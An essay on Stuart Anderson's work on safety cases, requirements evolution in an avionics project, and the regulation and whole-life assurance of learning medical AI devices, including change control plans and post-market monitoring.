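# Stuart Anderson on assurance and certification of learning and adaptive systems

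## Safety cases, certification and Anderson's early research on change

Stuart Anderson is Professor of Dependable Systems at the University of Edinburgh, which he joined in 1986. With lawyers, social scientists and medical-device specialists, he has argued that safety approval designed for a fixed product does not suit machine-learning software that changes after release. He studies socio-technical systems, meaning technology and the people and organisations around it. On his university profile, he gives his goal as systems that "evidently justify the trust we put in them". In his *Curriculum Vitae*, he describes starting with mathematical models of technical failure and then finding that the organisation around a system matters as much, because it can both cause failures and help recover from them. He has led research on safety cases since 1993 and contributed to European guidelines on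 the safety of medical devices.

### Safety cases and certification

Assurance means producing justified, evidence-based confidence that a system is acceptably safe. In many industries its central document is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, first presented in 1999, the York researchers Kelly and McDermid divide a safety case into requirements, evidence, argument and context. The context includes the assumptions behind the argument.

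One of their examples concerns the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The claim is that it responds in less than five seconds. The argument has two legs. An analysis of the longest path through the program puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and tests also show a response inside the limit, with some margin. The evidence consists of the analysis results and the test records. The analysis assumes that the engineers have the right figure for how long each computer instruction takes, and the 2.7-second result is unreliable if that figure is wrong.

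Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements. A safety case may help persuade that body, but writing the case and judging it are separate jobs. According to *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022), regulators certify civil aircraft, whereas car makers qualify their own vehicles against a safety standard.

For medical devices, the usual term is approval, and regulation has two stages. Before sale, the manufacturer submits evidence to an outside body for assessment. In the European Union this is often a notified body, an independent organisation designated to assess devices. The second stage, post-market surveillance, involves collecting and acting on evidence about the device in use after sale. The approval applies to the device as it was at the end of the first stage.

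With machine learning, it matters a good deal whether the device stays that way. A fixed model keeps the same parameters, the numbers set during training, once it is in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such models "locked", and said in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had allowed onto the market were typically locked. JD Supra, a legal news site, cites one device the agency had cleared, software that detects an eye disease called diabetic retinopathy.

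Manufacturers can also retrain a model periodically. In remarks reported by RYOrtho (2019), Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said that the company trains the algorithm on new data, then manually verifies and validates the new version. The model is fixed between updates, and an update that goes beyond the original authorisation may need a new review before sale. Regulators have since created the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer obtain approval for certain changes in advance. A continuously learning model, by contrast, adjusts itself to user data while in service, so it may give a different output for the same input than the version the FDA originally cleared. The term adaptive system covers both continuous learners and systems that their makers retrain so often that their behaviour keeps changing.

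### The avionics study

Anderson's early work on change dealt with conventional software and requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. He worked with Massimo Felici, whose doctorate he supervised. In *Controlling Requirements Evolution*, Anderson and Felici (2000) asked whether numerical measures could help engineers control changing requirements in a safety-critical avionics system. Their joint papers contain early parts of Felici's thesis, *Observational Models of Requirements Evolution* (2004), which sets out the data at length.

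The software had to meet the strictest level of DO-178B, a standard for certifying airborne software. A customer provided the general system requirements, and a supplier wrote the software and kept a repository of requirements changes, because every change had to be traceable for certification. The repository covered 22 successive releases of the requirements specification, each matching a release of the software. The specification described eight functions, F1 to F8, each in its own document. A change typically began with an anomaly report about a fault found during development, and the team assigned the repair to a particular release.

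The specification grew over the 22 releases. Engineers came to understand the requirements better and split them into smaller, more precise ones. They also discovered requirements that nobody had written down at the start, and testing led to further corrections. These changes happened even though the process was strict and the developers had strong reasons to settle the requirements early. Felici therefore treats such change as an essential feature of good design, whereas the usual view treated it as an error in the engineering process.

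Anderson and Felici first applied an existing measure, the Requirements Maturity Index. It takes the number of requirements in a release, subtracts the number that engineers added, deleted or modified for that release, and divides the result by the first number. A score of 1 means that nothing changed. The index does not account for changes in earlier releases, so it drops sharply when a release brings many changes and recovers at the next quiet release. *Quantitative Aspects of Requirements Evolution* (Anderson and Felici, 2002) therefore proposed including the history of changes, and the thesis defines two refinements. The table shows their values for an invented specification of 500 requirements, with 400 changes in total by release 10, 50 of them in release 10, and none in release 11.

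| Measure | Calculation | Release 10 | Release 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements Maturity Index | (requirements − changes in this release) ÷ requirements | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Requirements Stability Index | (requirements − all changes so far) ÷ requirements | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Historical Requirements Maturity Index | (requirements − average changes per release) ÷ requirements | 0.92 | 0.93 |

In the avionics data, the average number of changes per release kept rising and the stability index fell roughly linearly. The historical index dipped when a major release brought in large changes, then climbed again as the specification settled.

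The stability index falls partly because of how it is calculated. The running total of changes can never go down, so the index must fall unless the specification grows fast enough to compensate. The differences between functions are more informative. F1, which described the hardware architecture underlying the software, changed very little, and only in one early release. F5 and F6 finished with negative scores because each had gone through more changes than it had requirements. Functions that changed a lot in early releases seemed to change less in late ones, and vice versa.

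The functions also depended on one another. Felici counted a link between two functions when a single anomaly report had forced changes in both, and F4 and F8 shared five such reports. An engineer who knows this has a reason to check F8 when F4 changes, even if the documents show no connection.

The 2000 paper reported problems with using metrics to control requirements and favoured managing requirements by product line, a family of similar products with a stable core and known points of variation. F1 is the obvious candidate for such a core. The thesis warns that any simple account of maturity may mislead unless engineers read it against the development process that produced it. It also remarks that a plain history of changes can show a certifier that the team tracked them, yet give the developers no useful feedback.

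This was a single project, and Felici expects other projects to show other trends. The measures count changes without weighing them, so rewording a requirement for clarity can count as much as changing a variable's permitted range. The changes arose during development, before the system entered service. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* is a useful complement. It studies the onboard software of seven spacecraft and considers only requirements changes that followed from anomalies after launch.

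Felici's second case study, of a smart-card producer, is less quantitative but shows more of the organisation. It draws on interviews, project documents and a questionnaire of 152 questions. One issue on the company's list was that only two employees knew how to run a particular server and neither was on call, so it was unclear what would happen if the server failed while they were away. The response called for a procedure for handling support calls outside working hours. Changing the code could not have fixed this problem, which is roughly what Anderson means by calling a system socio-technical.

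### How a safety case goes out of date

When requirements change, the safety argument based on them needs to be reviewed. But Kelly and McDermid think a safety case will almost inevitably need updating even if the system and the regulations stay the same. Engineers usually write it before the system first operates, so it relies on predictions about how the equipment and its operators will behave, which experience may contradict. For example, a component may fail more often than estimated, or the owners of a power station may want to run it for longer than its designers intended.

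Their most telling example is a warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains. The original safety argument depends, perhaps implicitly, on drivers noticing the alarm and acting on it. If the buzzer sounds more often than it needs to, drivers can start cancelling it by reflex. One of the argument's premises is then false, even though the equipment still works as specified and the requirements are unchanged.

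Kelly and McDermid propose a repair procedure in two phases, damage and recovery. Suppose someone finds a flaw in the tool that produced the 2.7-second figure in the reactor example. In the damage phase, the engineer marks that evidence as doubtful and follows the links upwards to every claim that relies on it. The five-second claim is now in question, though the tests still support it. In the recovery phase, the engineer might accept a weaker argument for a while, or correct the tool and run the analysis again. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would restate the lower-level claim and the five-second claim would stand.

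The example turns out well because its designers had left a safety margin and used two kinds of evidence. Kelly and McDermid recommend both for arguments that have to survive change. With their method, software can flag each claim that a change might affect, but an engineer has to decide which claims it does affect and should record the reasons for leaving the others alone. The method will miss any dependency that nobody wrote down.

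Felici, working alone after the thesis, took up the same problem in air traffic control. He published two papers on it in 2005, one of them *Modeling Safety Case Evolution*. In *Evolutionary Safety Analysis*, he retells a case, first described by other researchers, about the claim that controllers would know when an aircraft flew too low. The first argument relied on accurate tracking information and on controllers who knew the terrain and could spot a violation. After an accident disproved it, the revised argument added an automatic warning and assumed that the alert would be enough to get the controller's attention. A second accident disproved that assumption. Felici contributed a formal way to record such a sequence, linking each version of the safety case to the problems that invalidated it and to the version that replaced it. He thought that existing notations recorded too little about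 how successive versions relate.

### What learning adds

In the avionics project, people changed what the software was meant to do by filing a report, editing a requirement and putting the new text into a numbered release. A continuously learning model can start to behave differently without any of these steps. For example, a requirement to detect diabetic retinopathy in a photograph of the eye stays the same after the model has learned from another thousand patients, although some of the model's answers may have changed. The product would still score 1, the maximum, on the Requirements Maturity Index because none of its requirements had changed.

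The closest precedent in the older literature is the train driver who stops noticing the buzzer, whose behaviour gradually changed while the documents stayed the same. In a learning system, the product itself gradually changes, so the test results in the safety case may describe a version that no longer exists. Periodic retraining is easier to handle because an engineer starts each update and can repeat the tests before release. Even then, there may be no written record of what the model now does differently.

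Researchers still regard this work as unfinished. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certification based only on a snapshot before deployment suits such systems poorly, and recommends tying each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence remains valid. Kelly and McDermid wanted something similar in 1999, but data from operation would now feed continuously into the argument. *CUBICS* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the safety argument valid throughout a system's life by monitoring the system and updating the case, but adds that current monitors typically report whether the system has broken a constraint and do not estimate the probability of failure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists among the obstacles an overload of operational evidence, the difficulty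 of revising arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards for doing so.

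## Why approving a fixed product does not suit learning software, 2020 to 2023

### The research node and the 2022 workshops

Anderson's work on medical AI belongs to a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, meaning machines and software that make decisions with little human involvement. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, set up seven groups called nodes, each with a theme such as security or verifiability. Subramanian Ramamoorthy of the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics led the node on governance and regulation, according to the university's announcement, *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project* (2020). The node ran from 1 November 2020 to April 2024, according to Horizon's project page, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Its researchers came from six universities and included computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists.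 Its outside partners included the Civil Aviation Authority, the eye-imaging company Optos and Adelard, a consultancy known for its work on safety cases.

The university's announcement illustrated the problem with an autopilot, which aviation rules accept largely because a pilot is there to anticipate trouble and take over. As software makes more decisions by itself, existing certification and assurance methods work less well, and it becomes harder to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. The TAS Governance Node planned to follow its partners' systems through the whole regulatory process and to develop tools for managing evidence about how systems fail.

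The node held two online workshops on medical AI in 2022. The first, on 25 January, dealt with regulating AI software as a medical device, and the second, on 27 April, with international alignment. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* (Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) lists the participants as health professionals, healthcare providers, regulators, bodies that digitise health systems, academics in law and regulatory science, and consultants. It does not list patients, though the workshops considered the views of patient groups. In April the organisers asked participants to reflect on their dealings with American, British and EU regulators. Britain could write its own rules after leaving the EU, so the question was how closely those rules should follow the American and European systems.

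Anderson then wrote up the results in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) with the legal scholar Phoebe Li of the University of Sussex, Robin Williams of Edinburgh and Stephen Gilbert of the Technische Universität Dresden. They call the products AI-enabled medical devices because AI may be only a minor part of how a device works. The paper mixes participants' comments with published research and the authors' own views. It gives neither the number of participants nor how many held each opinion, so its reports of "broad agreement" are hard to weigh.

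### The conflict between improvement and stable evidence

Medical device law developed around physical objects, which an engineer can inspect and test mechanically. When software arrived, regulators applied much the same principles to it. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting process in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*. The manufacturer defines, tests and documents the product, submits it for approval, then keeps its clinical behaviour the same while it is on sale. A substantial change requires a new approval. Anderson had no part in this earlier paper, and several of its authors worked for health-software companies, which stand to gain from quicker approval of updates. Still, Gilbert and colleagues grant that the old arrangement makes a product easy to trace and oversee, because everyone knows which version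 the evidence describes.

Developers of machine-learning software train a model, put it to use, learn from the results and train it again. Li and colleagues consider this cycle the best way to develop AI. But each round of training changes the model, and the effect is difficult to predict because performance depends on how closely the training data resemble the patients the device will be used on. A new version could perform better on average but worse for some patients. The old test results are therefore weaker evidence about the new version, and nobody can tell how much weaker without testing it.

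Checking the code is not enough because, as Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in 2021, a program can be perfectly written and documented while the model inside it fails. After a change, follow-up of a product on sale typically takes months or years to produce clinical data on enough patients, and a full regulatory reassessment generally takes many months. If a developer retrains a model every month and a clinical study takes six months, the developer will have replaced the model six times by the time the results come in.

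The developer can freeze the model, which keeps the existing evidence valid but gives up the improvement that further data might bring, or change it and gather evidence again. Regulators face the same choice when they decide what to approve, and writers on medical ethics call it "the update problem". According to *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2022), approving a system that keeps learning may expose patients to dangers that develop after approval, while approving only frozen systems limits what machine learning could do for them.

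It is not always clear which changes require a new approval. EU rules require one for "significant" updates, and Li and colleagues expect that manufacturers will often need to ask notified bodies which updates qualify. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026) explains that China's regulator is more specific. It does not allow a device to learn in use. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data must submit it again if its performance changes by a statistically significant amount, even for the better, but not if the change is smaller.

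The makers of the devices discussed in the 2023 paper chose to freeze their models. They trained them with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, then ran them without further learning in products approved in the EU, the UK and the US. The authors attribute this partly to regulation and clinical assurance, which both call for evidence about a specific product. That is plausible, but there is also a technical reason. Retraining can make a clinical model worse, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) reports that most updates in practice had been one-off because continual updating is so complex. Some developers would presumably have frozen their models under any rules. Most medical AI in use is still effectively locked, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026).

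### Gaps in the evidence

Even when the model stays the same, the evidence behind its approval can be limited. Workshop participants said that questions of ownership, consent and data protection made patient data hard to obtain. The data developers do obtain often differ in ethnic and socioeconomic make-up from the population the device will serve, and research cited by Li and colleagues links this to less accurate diagnosis for under-represented groups. Records of patients' age, gender and ethnicity are often incomplete, so developers may be unable to check for the problem.

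Their main example is a tool for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, which they say did not work on black skin because its developers had trained it on white patients. The newspaper article they cite has a more cautious headline, about a *risk* of *lower* accuracy on dark skin. The cautious version is enough for their argument, since a good average score is weak evidence of how well a tool works for a group that hardly appears in the test data.

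Performance can also vary between hospitals. A developer may train a model at one central site and sell it to hospitals that have different patients and record data differently. The authors add that, to be dependable, the software must fit in with the people, equipment and routines around it, a view Anderson had held since long before he worked on AI. Test results from the original site cannot show how well the software will fit in elsewhere.

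Some harm is visible only across a whole population. EU device law classifies products mainly by the physical harm they might do to an individual patient, and Li and colleagues argue that this leaves out the effects of bias. Suppose a tool misses one cancer in ten among most patients but two in ten among an ethnic minority. A clinic that sees five patients a year from that minority with the disease should expect one missed cancer a year instead of one every two years. The clinic could not tell this difference from bad luck. Someone would have to pool records from many clinics to see the pattern, and those records would have to include ethnicity. Li and colleagues think some such effects may take decades to become evident.

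Lawmakers were about to require explainability although there was no agreed way to measure it. Explainability here means an account of how a model works and why it reached a decision, including how it weighed different factors. Existing EU device rules required products to be safe and to perform as intended, but did not require them to be explainable. The draft EU AI Act, a general law on AI, would require high-risk systems, including medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. In 2023 the technical standards for measuring this were at an early stage, and there were no objective benchmarks. A developer could not know how much explanation would be enough, and two notified bodies might disagree about the same product. Moving a model from one setting to another could also make its output harder to interpret. A better measure of explainability would not replace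 clinical testing, because a model's answer can be wrong even when the reason given for it is clear.

### Fixed, retrained and continuously learning devices

All of these gaps affect even a fixed model on the day it goes on sale, so they are not really arguments about learning after release. The 2023 paper does not always separate these gaps from the problems that learning causes. It describes AI as something that "changes constantly", although the approved deep-learning models it discusses do not, and it ties the need for reform to how autonomous a system is. But a device can act alone without learning. Pacemakers, as Li and colleagues mention, have analysed signals and delivered treatment in real time for decades. The argument that evidence becomes outdated applies to devices that change, whether or not a doctor checks each result.

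Freezing a model does not keep its evidence up to date either, because the patients, equipment and medical practice around it keep changing. The authors mention attempts to model the spread of COVID-19, which struggled as the virus mutated and people changed their behaviour.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers had built and validated it with data from 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In 2021 outside researchers found that it was poor at identifying the onset of sepsis. Gilbert and colleagues argued that monitoring and periodic updates would have made it much safer. However, the model may have suited the new patients badly from the start, so the finding does not show that its performance had declined over time.

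*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports a clearer case from a British breast-screening programme. The AI's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0% after local calibration, then roughly tripled when the mammography machines received a software upgrade. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, had already set out plans to study this general kind of "drift" in its October 2022 roadmap, according to Covington's summary, *Change is coming for software and AI medical devices in the UK* (2022). The regulator also considered the existing systems for notifying and managing changes a poor fit for AI devices.

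I think of the choice facing developers as harder than the 2023 paper first makes it sound.

Freezing a model can make it less safe as well as prevent it from improving. If the model no longer suits its patients, the developer has to retrain or recalibrate it, and that change may require new evidence.

For software that a manufacturer retrains occasionally, the difficulty is mainly cost and delay, since the manufacturer can test each version before release. Gilbert and colleagues called the problems "minor" for such products and acknowledged that manufacturers had already taken machine-learning software through the EU system, though the process was burdensome. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) notes that makers of mammography AI regularly update their approved products. The 2023 paper's claim that the current system is "inadequate" therefore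 seems too strong for occasional retraining. It is more convincing when updates are frequent, especially for small companies, which struggle most with the time and expense of compliance. Once the gap between versions is shorter than a clinical study, a developer has to hold back each update or release it without clinical results.

Continuous learning causes what the 2021 paper called "major problems". There is no pause between versions for testing. If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies will also become different, and two people with identical scans could get different answers on the same day. An assessor would have no single version to examine.

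Continuous learning is the strongest argument against approving a fixed product, but also the one least tested by experience. The approved models were fixed, so the dangers and benefits of continuous learning were largely predictions. Li and colleagues offer no comparison showing that patients do better with a device that learns continuously than with one that its maker retrains and retests every few months. Without such a comparison, a regulator could reasonably keep continuously learning devices off the market and concentrate on making periodic updates cheaper. Anderson and his co-authors wanted rules that allowed learning in real time or close to it, so they had to work out what an approval should cover instead of a particular version.

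## The 2023 proposals for assurance over a product's whole life

### Approving changes in advance

Anderson and his co-authors wanted an approval to cover a set of permitted changes as well as the version the regulator has examined. Both of their 2023 papers build on the predetermined change control plan, which came from the FDA. As Gilbert and colleagues describe it, the plan has two parts. A "prespecification" limits what the manufacturer may change, and an "algorithm change protocol" sets out how it will make and test each change. For software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, the prespecification might permit retraining on photographs from new clinics but rule out diagnosing a second disease. The protocol would state where the photographs must come from, which cases the company must test the new version on, what score it needs and what happens if it falls short.

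Once the regulator has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that stays within it without applying again. Changes outside the plan go through normal approval. Gilbert and colleagues, writing without Anderson in 2021, considered this a fairly small departure from the old system. The regulator still decides before sale what is acceptable, but it judges a range of future behaviour instead of each new version. They expected the arrangement to keep patients safe, provided the regulator was sufficiently involved in overseeing data from everyday use.

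*Chapter 10* (2022), the software chapter of the British government's response to a public consultation, reported that half of 168 respondents supported change plans and 14% opposed them. Most of the rest did not know what such a plan would involve. Opponents argued that a small change to code can have unpredictable effects and that regulators would find problems harder to spot. The government decided to allow the plans but keep them voluntary. It did not confine them to AI, a decision Gilbert and colleagues called "revolutionary".

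A change plan deals with unpredictable effects by testing each new version, so it protects patients only as well as its tests do.

### A safe margin and different levels of scrutiny

Li and colleagues wanted regulators to define a "safe harbour", a margin within which a device's performance may change. They also proposed light checks for anticipated changes and a stricter, more sophisticated review for unanticipated ones. This distinction would not be enough without the margin, because a manufacturer can anticipate a change and still be surprised by its effect.

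Li and colleagues also suggested dividing the market into sectors, with requirements that depend on how severe the consequences of using the AI could be and how fast the data, the technology and medical practice change. A model that forecasts an epidemic would presumably need more frequent checks than one that measures bones. They thought regulators were already moving this way case by case, with more caution where risk was higher and more flexibility where a model was easy to explain. Explainability seems an odd reason for leniency, since they also say that nobody had an agreed measure of it. They do not say how to treat a device whose data hardly change but whose errors could be fatal.

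### How much evidence an update needs

The paper gives no figures for the safe margin, but an invented example shows what one would require. Suppose a screening tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it detects 90% of the people who have the disease. Its change plan allows sensitivity to fall by at most two percentage points, to 88%. The manufacturer retrains the tool and tests it on patients who have the disease. In each row of the table, the new version again detects 90% of them.

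| Diseased patients in the test | Detected | 95% margin | Plausible true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | ±9 points | 81% to 99% |
| 200 | 180 | ±4 points | 86% to 94% |
| 860 | 774 | ±2 points | 88% to 92% |

The margin allows for chance in which patients end up in the test. For a share *p* measured on *n* patients, it is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 200 patients, the company cannot show that its update complies with the plan. The new version scored as well as the old one, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be 86%, which is twice the permitted fall. With about 860 patients, the same score would just meet the limit. But a version exactly as good as the old one will score below 90% about half the time, and then it fails. For such a version to pass four times out of five, the company would need about 1,800 patients with the disease. If one person in 100 has it,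 the company would have to screen about 180,000 people to find them through ordinary screening.

Running both versions on the same patients helps, since only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on eight of the 200, four in each direction, the margin on the difference is a little under three points, which is still too wide for this plan.

The 40 patients in the first row could be an ethnic minority among the 200. Their range is so wide that a good overall score could hide a serious fall in sensitivity for this group. To measure sensitivity to within two points for every group, the company would need about 860 patients from each.

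The burden of proof also matters. A small test blocks the update if the manufacturer must show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than two points, but lets it through if a new review is necessary only when a test finds a statistically significant change. China's rule for retrained models, as *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes it, works in the second way. If the old version detected 180 of 200 patients and the new one detected 172 of a different 200, the apparent four-point fall would not be statistically significant, so the manufacturer would not need to resubmit. Li and colleagues do not say which way their safe margin would work, though for a rare disease that could matter more than the size of the margin.

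Small losses can also add up over a series of updates. If each version may be two points worse than the one before, five updates could take the tool from 90% to 80%. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this kind of decline, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". In one simulation, the manufacturer alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity (the share of healthy people whom a tool correctly clears). Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. A policy that compared each version only with its predecessor let both measures decline significantly.

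Comparing every update with the original version sets a minimum standard, but any later improvement can still be lost. The policies that controlled the decline compared each update with all previously approved versions and limited the risk of wrong approvals across the whole series of tests. When the simulated updates were large improvements, however, this caution left one of these policies about four points behind the policy that compared each update only with its predecessor.

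The careful policies also assume that patients stay broadly the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) raises this as a limit of such methods. It is a serious limit because changes in patients are a main reason for updating a model. Feng and colleagues suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. A change plan could include that fairly easily.

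### Checks after approval

One idea from the 2022 workshops was for an independent party to check a product's safety and effectiveness when it passes from development into use. The Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee that advises the British government, describes a practical way to run such a check in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (2022). In a "silent trial", the software analyses a hospital's current patients but its output does not influence their care. The hospital can see how the device would have performed before anyone relies on it.

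For devices already in use, Li and colleagues recommended the medical algorithmic audit, an existing method that systematically analyses a device's errors. They would also use it to examine how the hospital governs the device. The Regulatory Horizons Council explains that such an audit can identify "failure modes", which are weaknesses that make a device go wrong repeatedly, and can look at subgroups of patients separately. Auditors need access to individual patient records to do this. Li and colleagues also called for technical standards or automated tools to find biases and cases that the AI had missed.

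Li and colleagues also wanted incident reporting to be easier. The British government had considered making manufacturers put a "report adverse incident" link in their software. Just over half of the 178 people and organisations that answered this question were in favour. Objectors pointed out that some software has no screen to show a link on, and they worried about false reports. The government put the idea off, although it admitted in *Chapter 10* that its regulator was receiving only a "weak safety signal" because people were not reporting incidents. It had also seen reports rise appreciably under a special authorisation scheme that required the link. Li and colleagues called the decision a missed opportunity, and the government's own evidence gave them a good case.

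A link helps only when somebody notices a problem. A doctor may report a crash or an absurd result, but a slow fall in sensitivity produces no single event to report. According to *AEGIS*, published in October 2026, this is why the FDA's incident database cannot capture gradual decline. Detecting it requires audits and routine monitoring.

Anderson and his co-authors recommended that Britain adopt the US approach to change plans and the EU approach to post-market surveillance. Workshop participants strongly preferred the American approach to approval before sale, and most of them found the FDA's proposed framework pragmatic and clear. But Li and colleagues thought the FDA had given too little guidance on surveillance and on who must report incidents, so they favoured the EU's existing arrangements for both. The two approaches fit together well because a regulator that approves changes in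 advance has not seen the later versions and needs evidence from use to find out whether the plan is working.

The European half of the proposal may be weaker in practice than in theory. In 2021 Gilbert and colleagues described the EU's system for monitoring real-world performance as less established than the American one. Li and colleagues complain that the public cannot consult the EU's device database. They also warn that a "pick-and-mix" approach makes extra work for companies that trade across borders, and that Britain could be left able to import approved devices but not export its own. Their own proposal is a mixture, and they do not explain how it would avoid these problems.

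### Responsibility, cost and expertise

When an AI device harms a patient, the cause may lie in the training data, the model, the hospital's computers or the way staff used the output. Different organisations control these, which Li and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. EU device law holds the manufacturer responsible, while the draft AI Act divided duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems. The first remedy from the workshop discussion was to define clearly which duties belong to developers and which to those organisations. Participants also suggested group responsibility, for instance for a whole software team. Tracing systems could record who had handled the data and the software, and insurance or a special fund could compensate patients.

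Records like these would need to show which version of a model was running when the harm occurred. They can establish what happened, but somebody still has to decide who should have prevented it. The Regulatory Horizons Council proposed that the hospital and manufacturer agree by contract, before the hospital uses a device, how they will monitor it and respond to problems. They would also need a "Plan B" in case the hospital had to withdraw the device. This contract is probably the most useful of the measures, because it settles in advance who must act if something goes wrong.

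Small firms could find whole-life assurance harder to afford than a single approval, since they would have to write a plan, test every update and keep monitoring. Li and colleagues wanted start-ups and smaller companies to have priority in regulatory sandboxes, temporary schemes in which developers and regulators try out products and rules together. They also supported sandboxes involving several regulators. Some workshop participants wanted assessors to publish more of the documents they review, which could help newcomers see what evidence had been enough for others.

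None of this supplies test patients, so a start-up in a sandbox would still need its 860 cases. Access to shared data would probably help it more. The Regulatory Horizons Council recommended that the National Health Service host secure data environments, where manufacturers could monitor and update their models while the health service controlled access to the records.

There were also too few assessors. The Council reported that Britain's device regulator had lost experienced staff and some of its budget just as leaving the EU and AI increased its workload. The number of approved bodies had fallen far below what the country needed. In the EU, notified bodies found it hard to hire people who understood machine learning, and Li and colleagues mention that developers without a contract might wait a long time even for an answer to a question. The Council recommended long-term funding for the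 regulator and training for everyone involved, including hospital staff. Gilbert and colleagues suggested an EU expert panel on AI devices, since the existing panels each covered a medical discipline.

Change plans should reduce the number of applications, but each one will take more skill to assess. An assessor has to judge whether a testing method will catch bad versions that do not exist yet.

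With so little capacity, the British regulator was likely to rely on co-regulation, in which it shares governance with industry. Li and colleagues accepted that a fast-moving field may need this, but warned that it could lead to uneven standards and weaker accountability, so they proposed clear minimum standards that everyone must meet. The Regulatory Horizons Council also proposed requiring approved bodies to pass all their performance and safety data to the regulator, which at the time asked for such data only when it had a specific concern. The regulator could then notice if one approved body was more lenient than the others, provided it had enough staff to read the data.

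### Lessons from Europe and the Pre-Cert pilot

Gilbert and colleagues had a recent example of regulators who were not ready for their own rules. The EU adopted its current device law in 2017, partly in response to scandals over implants. The law made new demands on manufacturers, but the EU had too few notified bodies to assess them under the new rules, and the necessary IT systems were not ready. Approvals fell behind. According to anecdotal reports, companies that used to seek approval in Europe first began going to the US instead. Legislators eventually proposed letting some older devices stay on sale until as late as the end of 2028, but this did not directly help new ones.

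Gilbert and colleagues concluded that legislators should introduce such rules in stages, give organisations more incentive to become notified bodies, and keep new IT systems optional until they work. They feared that the AI Act would cause the same shortage.

They also proposed four principles for monitoring regulation itself, which treat a new law much like a medical device:

1. Legislators define its purpose and assess its likely effects.
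2. An independent body checks it against performance requirements.
3. Officials collect data on how well it works in practice, in something close to real time.
4. When its implementation goes wrong, they look for the root cause, and the people in charge are accountable for the effects.

The third principle looks the most useful. Gilbert and colleagues admit that an advance assessment would have struggled to predict how many organisations would apply to become notified bodies. But officials could have counted the applications and measured the waiting times as they went along. An independent oversight body would be harder to set up. Gilbert and colleagues concede that it could add more complexity and that it is not obvious who should sit on it.

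In the US, the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, which began in 2017, tested whether the agency could rely partly on assessing the company instead of examining every product in full. It appraised software makers on their "culture of quality" and their ability to monitor products in use. The nine participants included Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson. Gilbert and colleagues regarded the pilot as a sandbox and thought it should have given priority to smaller firms, which produce many of the field's innovations.

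The FDA's final report on the pilot, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gives a legal reason for the small number of participants. A federal agency needs special permission before it can ask ten or more parties for the same information. The FDA also had to confine the formal trial to one approval route, so it had few devices to work with. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would have applied to equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot. Participants volunteered much information, but the FDA could not demand more than the law already required, and it struggled to make the information consistent across companies. It concluded that the approach was not practical without new legislation.

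That conclusion counts against Gilbert and colleagues' preference for guidance over new legislation for AI devices in the EU. They thought another law might have unintended consequences like those of 2017, and that flexible guidance would suit an industry with many small companies. Li and colleagues add that AI products change faster than parliaments can legislate. These are good reasons to keep technical detail out of statutes. But guidance cannot give a regulator new powers, and the Pre-Cert pilot failed largely because the FDA lacked the powers it needed.

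In 2022 the British government took a reasonable compromise position, leaving AI-specific requirements to guidance but holding that change plans needed a "clear legislative foothold". *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, published in March 2026, reports that EU device law still has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that keep learning after release.

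## Hospitals, regulators and self-driving vehicles from 2024 to 2026

### Evidence from the place of use

The 2023 proposals depend on evidence about how a device performs after it goes on sale, and much of that evidence has to come from hospitals. In 2024, Robin Williams, Anderson and colleagues published four case studies of diagnostic AI in hospitals. In two, developers and clinicians were still trying to show that a tool could be useful in practice. In the other two, hospitals were rolling out more established tools and extending their use.

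Clinicians examined the tools' performance critically and relied on a tool only where its results had proved trustworthy. The researchers saw this as a working model of responsible use, although nobody had coordinated it. This selective reliance also means that clinicians can use a tool more narrowly than its approval allows.

Selective reliance works only if the staff know which cases a tool handles poorly, and an update can change which cases those are. Suppose radiologists have learned that a program detects large brain bleeds well and small ones poorly. After retraining, it might be better at small bleeds and slightly worse at large ones, while the radiologists kept relying on it as before. The manufacturer could test the new version, find it better overall, and still miss this problem, because it comes from what the staff believe about the tool.

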